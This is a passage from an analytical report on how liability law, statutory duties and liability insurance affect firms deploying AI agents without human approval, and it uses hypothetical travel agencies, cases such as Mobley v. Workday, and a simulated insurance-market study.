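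Partial use also reduces the pressure to copy a bold rival, whose advantage this year falls from $50,000 to $20,000. However, the agency cannot learn whether an agent would leak a passport if the agent never sees one, so it still depends on somebody else for that information. It could instead run a small trial with a few customers' details, from which it might learn more, but at greater risk to those customers.

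A firm could restrict the AI's tasks, access or autonomy, and many of the large firms in the surveys of agent autonomy had chosen one of these limits. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a similar approach for governments, a "regulatory sandbox" that allows the new technology immediately in sectors where it could do little damage and keeps it out of the others until it has a better safety record. A firm can apply the same rule to its own departments.

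Firms that use AI narrowly are not always being cautious, however. Bonney and colleagues found that 65% of firms limited generative AI to three or fewer kinds of task, most often writing. The NC Department of Commerce reported that 63% of North Carolina businesses using AI had made no operational changes to support it, and only 16% had trained their current staff. Many of these firms may simply have bought a subscription and left employees to work out how to use it.

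Firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better commercially, but successful firms also have more money to spend on AI projects and more departments in which to try them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a cautious firm would earn more by removing its limits on AI use.

### AI that arrives anyway

A firm that has decided against AI may still have employees who use it. In the Census survey, firms where workers used AI accounted for 41% of employment, while firms that used it as a business accounted for 32%. People often call such use "shadow AI" when the employer has not approved it. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) treats it as a threat to the security of critical infrastructure. Some of the surveys it cites come from companies such as Josys and Reco, which sell software for managing the applications employees use.

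The Census gap is a poor measure of unapproved use. The question about employees covered the last six months and the question about the business covered the last two weeks, so a firm that used AI in the autumn and then stopped could count only in the employee figure. A manager may also know about and welcome an employee's use of a chatbot without considering it use by the business. The gap also leaves out use that employees hide from their managers, because managers cannot report it.

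If staff ignore a ban on AI, a firm can end up with fewer precautions in practice than it would have under a permissive policy. When a travel agent pastes a customer's passport details into a chatbot through a personal account, the agency cannot limit what data the chatbot receives or find out later what happened. It could do both with an approved tool.

A firm can also get AI through software it already uses. In January 2025 Google stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an add-on to its business email and document software and included it in the standard plans. The price of one common plan rose from $12 to $14 per user per month, so a firm that had declined to pay $20 extra for AI now paid $2 extra and received it. An administrator could switch many of the features off, but had to notice them first. The default limits that the drug company MSD places on its suppliers' agents avoid part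 of this problem, but a small travel agency is more likely to accept whatever settings come with an update.

### Firms that changed their minds

JPMorgan Chase restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. By the summer of 2024, it had given tens of thousands of them an AI assistant that used an outside developer's models through the bank's own system. Its early caution did not prevent it from adopting AI later. But the bank could afford to build a controlled alternative, while a small firm would probably have to buy one.

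Other companies have scaled back their use of AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. McDonald's ended a trial in 2024 in which AI took orders at more than 100 drive-throughs, but said it still expected to use voice ordering in future. Sinch's survey suggests that such withdrawals are common.

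Klarna and McDonald's restored human service after trying AI, even though their rivals were free to keep automating. Both could do so fairly cheaply, by hiring more staff or putting employees back at the drive-through. Their examples are less reassuring for a firm considering whether to give an agent its customers' passport details, because that decision may be harder to undo.

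## Does liability restrain the boldest deployers?

If a travel agency's AI agent leaks customers' passport details, the customers may be able to make the agency pay for the damage. An agency that expects this will add their losses to its own accident cost. In the earlier two-agency example, an agency with a high enough accident cost kept human approval whatever its rival did. Liability might therefore restrain a bold firm, or at least discourage others from following it, but only if the firm expects victims to sue and has the money to pay them.

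### Negligence and strict liability

A firm under strict liability pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule for business accidents. Strict liability mostly covers defective products and unusually dangerous activities.

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an owner is negligent to leave out a precaution if:

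cost of the precaution < chance of an accident × size of the loss

If a precaution only makes an accident less likely, the relevant figure is the reduction in probability. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in harm in a year, and a human approval step would cut this to 3% at a cost of $60,000. The step prevents an expected $200,000 in harm, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent.

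A rich and well-informed firm would keep the step under either rule. The step lowers the firm's expected bill from $500,000 to $300,000 under strict liability, and to nothing under negligence, where a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

The rules differ more in whether they encourage the firm to use the agent at all. If the agent saves $200,000 a year before the cost of approval, a careful firm would lose $160,000 under strict liability and would give the agent up. Under negligence it would gain $140,000 and carry on, leaving the victims to bear the remaining $300,000 of expected harm. A negligence rule can therefore make firms careful in how they use AI while leaving them too willing to adopt it. (This ignores any benefit to customers, which is why Choi and colleagues would make a firm pay only part of the harm.)

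### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and a 5% chance of causing $10 million in harm. It expects to pay $50,000, not $500,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is called judgment-proof, and liability deters it less than it would a firm that could pay in full.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects precautions. The table applies that reasoning to the $60,000 approval step.

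| Firm's assets | Expected payment without the step | Saved by the step under strict liability | Saved by the step under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Under either rule, the firm with $1 million drops the step and the firm with $10 million keeps it. The firm with $2 million drops it under strict liability but keeps it under negligence, because taking reasonable care frees it from liability. Shavell therefore concludes that the problem is milder under negligence.

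That conclusion assumes that care takes effort but no money. If care costs money, strict liability produces more of it than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*. One reason is that a firm ruined by an accident would also lose any money it had saved by skipping precautions, so its victims in effect pay for some of the precautions it takes. Human approval costs wages, so it is unclear whether strict liability or negligence would do more to make a poorly funded deployer keep it.

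Like Cedar, the agency with only $300,000 to lose, the firm with $1 million looks reckless from outside but may have the same risk appetite as the firm with $10 million. Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A large company can also put a risky service into a subsidiary with few assets.

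### Which bold firms would liability change?

The five travel agencies from the beginning would respond differently to a larger legal bill. Only Ash kept human approval when a failure would cost $1 million. Fir accepts an expected loss of up to $150,000 and puts the chance of failure at 10%, so it would restore human approval if the bill rose above $1.5 million. Birch accepts only $50,000 but puts the chance at 2%, so the bill would have to exceed $2.5 million. Liability would therefore restrain Fir, which has an unusual appetite for risk, sooner than Birch, which is only optimistic about the chance of failure. Cedar would not respond to any increase, because it could not pay, and Elm would not respond until it noticed the danger.

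Liability can also stop a bold firm's practice from spreading, even if the bold firm itself doesn't change. In the example of two agencies, the one with an accident cost of 5 went fast, and its rival with a cost of 15 followed. Suppose stricter liability raises the rival's cost to 25, but the bold agency is judgment-proof, so its cost stays at 5. The rival then keeps its approval step, but it earns 30 while the bold agency earns 55. If the rival cannot survive on 30, liability preserves its approval step only until it closes.

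One remedy Shavell discusses is requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude some that ought to operate. A chemical plant could cause several million dollars in losses, yet accidents might be so rare that the expected loss was only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out owners who could easily afford the expected loss. Shavell (2005) repeats this warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The warning would apply to most new travel agencies.

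Courts could instead extend liability to a party with more money and some control over the firm, such as its parent company. For AI, that party might be the developer, which can limit what its customers do with a model. Regulators could also require specific precautions, if they know which ones to require, and criminal penalties might deter managers who have little money at stake. Compulsory insurance is another possibility, but it also has problems.

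### When few victims sue

A firm's expected bill also depends on how many victims make a claim. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers, costing each of them $800. The total harm is $800,000, but if only one in a hundred goes to a tribunal and wins, the airline pays $8,000. A $50,000 precaution would then look wasteful even to an airline with billions in assets.

Jake Moffatt is unusual because he did claim about that sum from Air Canada, and won. A small claims tribunal heard the case, and its decisions do not bind other courts. *Moffatt* still helps later claimants, because any company that blames its chatbot will have to explain why its argument is better than Air Canada's. But the case would hardly have changed the airline's calculations unless many more passengers had also made claims.

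### Does common practice become the legal standard?

A firm accused of negligence often argues that it did what other firms do. If courts accepted that defense, bold firms could lower the legal standard by persuading enough others to copy them.

*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the best-known American case against this. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. According to Hand, who also wrote this judgment, only one company on the coast generally equipped its tugs with receivers, but the court still held the owner of the two tugs liable. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

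The trial judge had read the evidence differently and found that tugs commonly carried radios, so the owner might have lost even if custom had decided the matter. Courts still treat common practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they make the final decision themselves. If all eleven agencies in a city dropped human approval, a judge could still find them all negligent.

Custom has carried more weight in medicine, where judges are reluctant to choose between treatments. In England, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) established that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors disagree. A later decision lets courts reject a practice that has no logical basis. American courts also traditionally let the profession set its own standard, though many states now ask what a reasonable doctor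 would do. In a rare exception, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

Where courts give heavy weight to custom, the law itself can create strategic complementarity. Suppose each of the eleven agencies expects to pay $50,000 if it drops human approval while most of the trade keeps it. If six drop it and the courts then treat their practice as reasonable, the other five can also drop it without expecting to pay the $50,000. Under *Bolam*, the bold firms might not need a majority, since a respectable minority can be enough. A group of hospitals that let AI read scans without a doctor could therefore make the practice legally safer for others if responsible specialists supported it, but travel agencies have no comparable profession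 to support them.

### When not using AI looks negligent

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court faulted the tugs' owner for failing to adopt a new technology. A court could use the same reasoning against a hospital that did not use AI. If a cheap system reliably found cancers that radiologists missed, a patient whose cancer went unnoticed could argue that the hospital should have used it, and the argument would become stronger as more hospitals bought the system.

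Liability would then pressure cautious firms to adopt AI, but it would not necessarily reduce precautions. The hospital could meet its duty by using the system and having a doctor check the result, and a court might well require both.

The argument works only where AI prevents harm that somebody could sue over. A travel agency that processes refunds by hand may be slower and lose customers, but few customers could sue over an extra day's wait. For most firms under pressure to adopt AI, the pressure is commercial rather than legal.

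### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American case about AI in hiring is against Workday, which sells recruitment software to the employers that deploy it. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and says he has anxiety and depression, claims that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Much of the case rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a selection method can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended it to.

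Workday does not employ the people it screens for its customers, so Mobley had to explain why employment law applied to it. According to the law firm Akin, the court accepted at an early stage that Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", because they had handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. That ruling relied heavily on how much decision-making authority the software had. A deployer that removes its own reviewers may therefore increase its supplier's legal exposure as well as its own, which would give the supplier a reason to discourage removing them.

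On 16 May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), this allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over.

The 2026 rulings in *Mobley v. Workday* mostly decided which claims could continue. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the order of 6 March as "not much, carry on". The more important ruling, on 22 June, let claims under California's employment law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows disparate impact claims under federal age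 discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Flanagan (2026), in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*, reports that the court ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company using its AI hiring tools, and takes this as a sign that liability could spread to those employers. But the list would also help to find applicants who are entitled to notice of the case, which may be why the court ordered it.

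More than 15,000 applicants have joined the collective action against Workday over AI hiring bias, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the court to break it up, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, each applicant will have to sue alone, and many will presumably give up. The expected cost of a biased tool could then fall sharply even if the tool and the law stayed the same.

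No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates, and no employer has had to pay as a result of the case. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, are also suing a supplier, which they allege scored applicants without adequate disclosure. Suing suppliers makes sense for applicants, because one case can cover many employers' decisions and a large software company can afford to pay.

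Private cases matter more because the federal government has done little. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in a brief but had never sued over an employer's use of AI. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority.

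### How contracts divide the loss

A deployer that has to pay a victim may try to recover the money from the AI's developer. Contracts for business software often cap the developer's liability at a modest sum, such as a year's fees. If a travel agency pays $24,000 a year for an AI agent that causes $10 million in harm, that cap leaves the agency with almost the whole loss, even if the fault was mainly in the model.

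Contracts may also contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another firm's legal liability. A developer might indemnify its customers against copyright lawsuits, and a customer might indemnify the developer against claims that arise because the customer broke the usage policy. An indemnity binds only the firms that agreed to it, so a passenger whose details leaked can still sue either firm. It is also limited by what the firm giving it can pay, so an indemnity from an agency with $1 million is worth at most $1 million.

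An indemnity can make a deployer bolder, because the developer pays for the deployer's mistakes. A low limit on the developer's liability can make the deployer more cautious, but it also gives the developer less reason to make the model safe. Some firms may not know which of these arrangements applies to them. Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reports IBM research in which many British businesses were split over who is responsible for AI.

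Colorado has restricted contracts that shift liability for AI discrimination between developers and deployers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault between the two according to how much each contributed. It also voids any contract term that would make one pay for the other's own discrimination. A developer that has given its customers the required documentation is not liable if a deployer uses its system in a way the developer never intended or marketed. An employer that uses a general chatbot to reject job applicants could therefore face the claim alone.

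### Duties written into statute

Legislators have also given deployers duties that apply before anybody sues. Most of them are very new or have not started.

| Rule | Applies from | Firms covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 | 1 October 2026 | Employers | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Mostly manufacturers, including developers | Liability for defective products without fault |
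| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Firms of any size that use AI in important decisions about people | Notice, explanation and human review |
| California's privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Larger firms that make such decisions without human involvement | Notice, and usually an opt-out or human appeal |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Users of AI in hiring, credit, education and similar fields | Human oversight, and suspension if a system is dangerous |
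| EU AI Act, high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 | Users of AI in products such as medical devices | The same |

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into products on 2 August 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both, as the National Law Review reports. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, lists the new dates. The Act's transparency duties, however, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. These require, for example, a deployer that publishes a deepfake to disclose that AI made it, but they do not require anyone to check the refunds an AI agent issues.

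The EU's Product Liability Directive will affect developers more than deployers. According to Inside Privacy, it makes manufacturers and some other businesses in the supply chain liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it now covers AI and other software. The law firm Reed Smith notes that it also makes defects easier for claimants to prove. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, but Jones Day (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft laws.

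A travel agency that only uses an AI agent will not usually count as its manufacturer under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), which leaves other claims, such as those based on contract or fault, to national law. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination on their own, so a wrong refund or an unfair job rejection would not be enough for a claim under it. Its main effect on bold deployers may be indirect. If strict liability leads a developer to make its model safer for everyone, bold firms will receive the safer model too.

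### Colorado's new law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops that duty and annual impact assessments, and that fines can reach $20,000 per violation.

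The law covers AI that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. It would cover a travel agency's tool for screening job applicants but not its AI agent that handles refunds. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a correction of inaccurate data and a human review.

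The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system and must not accept its answer by default. But the deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If courts judge that by what most firms do, a drop in typical precautions could weaken the duty.

The start date is not quite certain. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that a lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay it, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

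### Which rules bind a bold firm more?

A duty to have a person review decisions adds little cost for a firm that already does so and more for one that has stopped. Colorado's right to human review and the AI Act's duty of human oversight therefore burden bold deployers more than cautious ones. Notices and records, which Colorado firms must keep for three years, cost both about the same.

California's regulations come closest to targeting the boldest deployers. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if a business uses AI to make a significant decision without human involvement. They don't apply if a human reviewer understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A firm that drops the reviewer takes on new duties, so it saves less money by doing so.

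But the regulations mostly exempt firms with revenue below about $28 million, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Many judgment-proof firms are small enough to be exempt. Colorado has no such threshold. An agency like Cedar could also pay a $20,000 fine, so the threat of one could influence it when the threat of a $10 million award would not.

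Colorado law also treats ignorant firms more leniently than bold ones. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and he or she must normally give a firm 60 days to fix a correctable violation. A firm that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly has no right to that period. Elm, which had never thought about the danger, would get a warning, while Fir might not. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but objects that the promise is not binding and that nobody has defined those terms.

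Enforcement may be limited in any case. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for enforcement in 2026–27, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee's time. Individuals cannot sue under the new law, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination law.

### Evidence that liability changes deployment

No study has yet examined whether these cases or laws made deployers more careful. Surveys of firms that don't use AI suggest that legal risk is not the main obstacle. But those surveys are about adoption, and a firm willing to use AI might still keep a human reviewer on its lawyers' advice.

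Single cases are hard to interpret. Air Canada's chatbot appeared to be missing from its website when *Moffatt* made the news in February 2024, but the airline may have removed it for reasons unrelated to the claim.

New York City's record is longer. Since July 2023, employers there have had to commission an independent bias audit each year if they use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that ignored the rule for a year could in theory owe about $546,500, enough to worry most small firms. But as Mills reports, the state comptroller found in December 2025 that enforcement had been ineffective, partly because officials misrouted complaints and checked published audits only superficially. The city has agreed to most of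 the comptroller's recommendations, so employers that skipped the audit may now face a greater risk of fines.

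## Do insurers hold the boldest deployers back?

Liability insurance moves the cost of an accident from a firm to its insurer. If a travel agency's AI agent leaks passport details and the customers win $10 million, an insured agency may pay only a small part of it. The insurer has more reason than the agency to want a person to approve the agent's actions. Insurance may therefore make a bold firm more careful if the insurer insists on precautions, and less careful otherwise.

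### How an insurer can raise precautions

Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask what the agent can access, how the firm tested it and who can switch it off. It can charge less for good answers or refuse to cover a firm with bad ones. It can also make human approval a condition of cover and reject a claim if the firm has stopped requiring it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists these tools along with monitoring, safety advice and deductibles, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself.

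In the earlier negligence example, a $60,000 approval step cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 3%, which lowered the expected loss from $500,000 to $300,000. If an insurer set its premiums equal to the expected loss, the step would save the firm $200,000 in premiums, and almost any firm that bought the policy would keep the step.

This would narrow the differences between the five travel agencies. Fir is willing to accept the danger and Birch doubts that it exists, but a discount could appeal to both. Elm would at least learn of the danger from the application form. Cedar is harder to influence because it might never buy a policy. A firm with $1 million in assets expects to lose only $50,000 a year without insurance, so it has little reason to pay $300,000 for a policy unless the law or a large customer requires one.

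### How insurance can lower them

If the premium is the same whether or not the firm keeps the step, and the policy pays for everything, the step still costs the firm $60,000 but all the savings go to the insurer. Economists call this moral hazard, the loss of a reason to take care when somebody else bears the damage. A deductible would have to exceed $3 million before the step saved the firm more than it cost. With a deductible of $1 million, the step would save the firm only $20,000.

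A single premium also makes careful firms subsidise careless ones. If half the insured firms keep human approval and half do not, the insurer needs about $400,000 from each firm to cover claims. Careful firms then pay $100,000 more than their claims cost, and careless firms pay $100,000 less. Some careful firms may respond by dropping human approval. Others may drop the insurance, which would raise the premium for the firms that stay.

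Insurers also compete with one another, and one that asks few questions may win business, just as a lenient emissions-testing station does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects examples from both sides of a long dispute over whether insurance reduces harm. Some insurers have audited their customers and enforced private safety codes, while others have charged too little to gain market share, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The article concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. It argues that there is more potential for this with catastrophes than with small product accidents, which firms already have commercial reasons to avoid. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents.

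### The exclusions of January 2026

An insurer that cannot price a risk may decide not to cover it. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that AI is hard to price because there is little history of losses and because a single error could produce thousands of identical claims, as when a badly adjusted system on a production line passes a whole defective batch.

General liability policies cover injuries, property damage and some harms from advertising. Most American insurers base theirs on wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three kinds of harm if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the advertising cover, and CG 35 08 applies to harm from a firm's products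 and finished work. ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses, so it would apply to a travel agency's chatbot.

A firm may lose cover for even slight use of AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the policy's AI exclusion could still apply. An exclusion this broad treats a firm that checks every AI output the same as one that checks none, so it gives neither a reason to check.

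The number of policies that contain these exclusions is unknown. Insurers must usually file new wording with each state, and Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, uses the 2,369 figure and names Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed exclusions by April. The article's title refers to policies, but the figure is a count of filings, and one filing could lead to thousands of policies or to none.

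Insurers often file forms as a precaution. According to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, insurers may file a form to keep it available and then add it only to the policies of customers they consider risky. Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings in the first months of the year. About 40% of the filings were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a firm's main policy has run out. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, did not know in July how many insurers were using them.

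For a travel agency, the general liability exclusions may matter less than they appear to. A leak of passport details would more often lead to a claim on a cyber policy, and *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, calls cyber policies the most stable source of cover for AI risks. Fenwick found the harshest changes in policies that protect directors and employers, where several insurers have added "absolute" exclusions for claims arising from any use of AI. An employer that screens job applicants with AI could lose its cover for discrimination claims like those in *Mobley v. Workday*.

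John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects to broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes Doyle's warning in October of "real confusion and uncertainty", and a remark that there had been very few claims so far. Doyle's colleague Nick Studer added that much AI risk is an old risk in a new form, and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers offering it, but the argument is still a good one. If a clerk approves a bad refund that an AI agent recommended, a lawyer could plausibly blame either the clerk or the agent.

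### Policies that do not mention AI

Many policies neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The report also describes this exposure as largely unpriced. Critics of the report have pointed out that AIUC would gain if firms bought specialist policies instead.

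If that is right, silent cover is close to the single-premium case. An agency that lets its AI agent issue refunds without approval pays about the same as one that requires approval, and the insurer may not know which of them requires it. Silent cover could therefore be making bold deployment cheaper, though a firm that expects a long dispute over its claim will not feel fully protected.

*Gallagher Re*, an article about the reinsurance broker of that name, cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The survey is compatible with Doyle's remark that there have been few claims, because each professional may have hundreds of clients.

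### Cover written for AI

Other insurers are offering cover that names AI. CFC has added such wording to its cyber and professional policies. Armilla sells only AI insurance, and its backers include Chaucer, Axis Capital and Swiss Re (Araullo, 2026, *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*). Figures on price and take-up are scarce. Fenwick says only that these products are at an early stage and "not yet widely adopted". Rosanes adds that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer under the state's usual rules, replaces the cover that the general liability exclusions remove.

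Specialist insurance has the best chance of setting a safety standard because the insurer has to examine the AI before pricing the policy. AIUC, for example, certifies and insures AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, requires tests of the agent itself and covers areas including security, reliability, privacy and accountability. This may discipline suppliers more than deployers, because a travel agency could rent a certified agent and then give it every permission available.

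Ordinary insurers have begun to ask about AI too. Chubb gives brokers a list of questions to raise with clients, including whether their directors' insurance covers investigations into how they govern AI. Such a question could alert Elm to a danger it had missed, but Elm would not have to act on it.

Competition could make insurers either more or less of a check on risky AI use. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* warns that insurers that only exclude AI may lose business to those willing to cover it. Those that do cover it might compete by measuring risk better, or by asking less of the firms they insure. The filing analysts cited by Big “I” expect some exclusions to make exceptions for AI use that a firm has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Such exceptions would reward firms for taking precautions, which a blanket exclusion cannot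 do.

### Three firms that lose their cover

Suppose three firms use the same agent as before, with the same $60,000 approval step. Each has a policy that covers AI accidents in full at a fixed premium, so the step would save the firms nothing and none keeps it. Their insurer then adds an AI exclusion, and each firm must now pay for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets.

| Firm | Assets | Apparent yearly saving from the step, before the exclusion | Apparent yearly saving from the step, after it | Response |
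|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 million | $0 | $200,000 | Restores human approval |
| Small | $1 million | $0 | $20,000 | Does nothing |
| Unaware | $10 million | $0 | $0 | Does nothing |

The large firm restores human approval if the agent saves it more than $360,000 a year, which is the cost of that approval plus the remaining expected harm. Otherwise it does better to stop using the agent. Fenwick notes that some companies are considering captives, which are insurers they own, to fill gaps in their cover. A captive keeps the losses within the group, so the large firm would still have reason to be careful.

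The small firm is judgment-proof, so it would not pay for most of the damage with or without the exclusion. Its victims could have collected $10 million from the insurer before the exclusion, but now they can collect at most $1 million from the firm.

The firm that is unaware of gaps in its cover has as much to lose as the large one, but it believes its insurer will pay. Such firms may be common. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, tells brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered. Fenwick adds that insurers sometimes narrow cover through definitions and revised forms instead of an obvious exclusion, so a firm may discover the gap only when it makes a claim.

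Withdrawing cover can therefore widen the differences between firms. The large firm now pays for an approval step that its small rival doesn't have, and it may face pressure to drop the step.

Offering the small firm AI cover only if it restores human approval might not work either. Even if the cover were free, restoring approval would cost the firm $60,000, while going without cover would cost it an expected $50,000. An owner who dreaded bankruptcy might still accept. The insurer would have more influence if the condition applied to the firm's whole policy, including fire and theft, or if large customers refused to deal with uninsured agencies.

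### A simulated market

Insurance may also affect how many firms use AI. Yuan, Wei and colleagues studied this in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (August 2026), using a simulated economy of 300 firms in 11 industries. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made each firm's decisions about adopting AI, renewing contracts and buying insurance. It received a description of the firm's cash, risk tolerance and past losses, and of how many neighbouring firms used AI. The firms could choose among four AI suppliers and four private insurers, with a fifth insurer as a last resort.

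To generate accidents, a separate AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as tidying files and drafting emails, in isolated workspaces. A program checked the results and converted mistakes into financial losses. Yuan and colleagues then simulated 300 days of the economy with insurance and 300 without it, and repeated the comparison three times.

On average, 84.4% of firms were using AI at the end when insurance was available, compared with 75.0% when it was not. The gap ranged from 5.9 to 13.4 percentage points across the three comparisons. With insurance available, average bankruptcies fell from 4.33 firms to 1.33. Insurance kept firms solvent by paying them soon after a loss. It did not make the AI safer, because both versions of the economy used the same record of mistakes.

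One case involves a medium-sized financial company that resembles the cautious firm in the claim about bold deployers. The company was cautious at first, then noted that most of the market had adopted AI and that "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer". It adopted AI from the most expensive of the four suppliers, which also had the lowest risk. So pressure from rivals led the company to adopt AI, but not to choose a less safe supplier.

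The case is weak evidence about real companies. Yuan and colleagues wrote the program so that a firm needed a lower score to adopt AI as more of its neighbours did so. They built in part of the effect of insurance as well, by having the program discount neighbours' adoption by 20% without insurance and by less with it. The language model also learned from human writing, in which executives often worry about falling behind, and it may have repeated that worry. The field experiments on European and German firms are better evidence about how companies respond to one another.

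The results also depended on how the firms made decisions. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the language model with fixed formulas and kept insurance available, adoption was 75.8% and an average of 4.67 firms went bankrupt, about as many as in the original economy without insurance. Far fewer firms bought insurance. The main results come from only three pairs of runs with one small model. The simulation also assumes that insurers pay valid claims immediately and that no fault hits all of a supplier's customers at the same time.

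On safety standards, the most important limitation is that Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard fixed. An insured firm could not become more careless, and an insurer could not demand an approval step. If real firms took the same care with insurance as without it, wider adoption would still cause more accidents in total, and insurers would pay for more of them.
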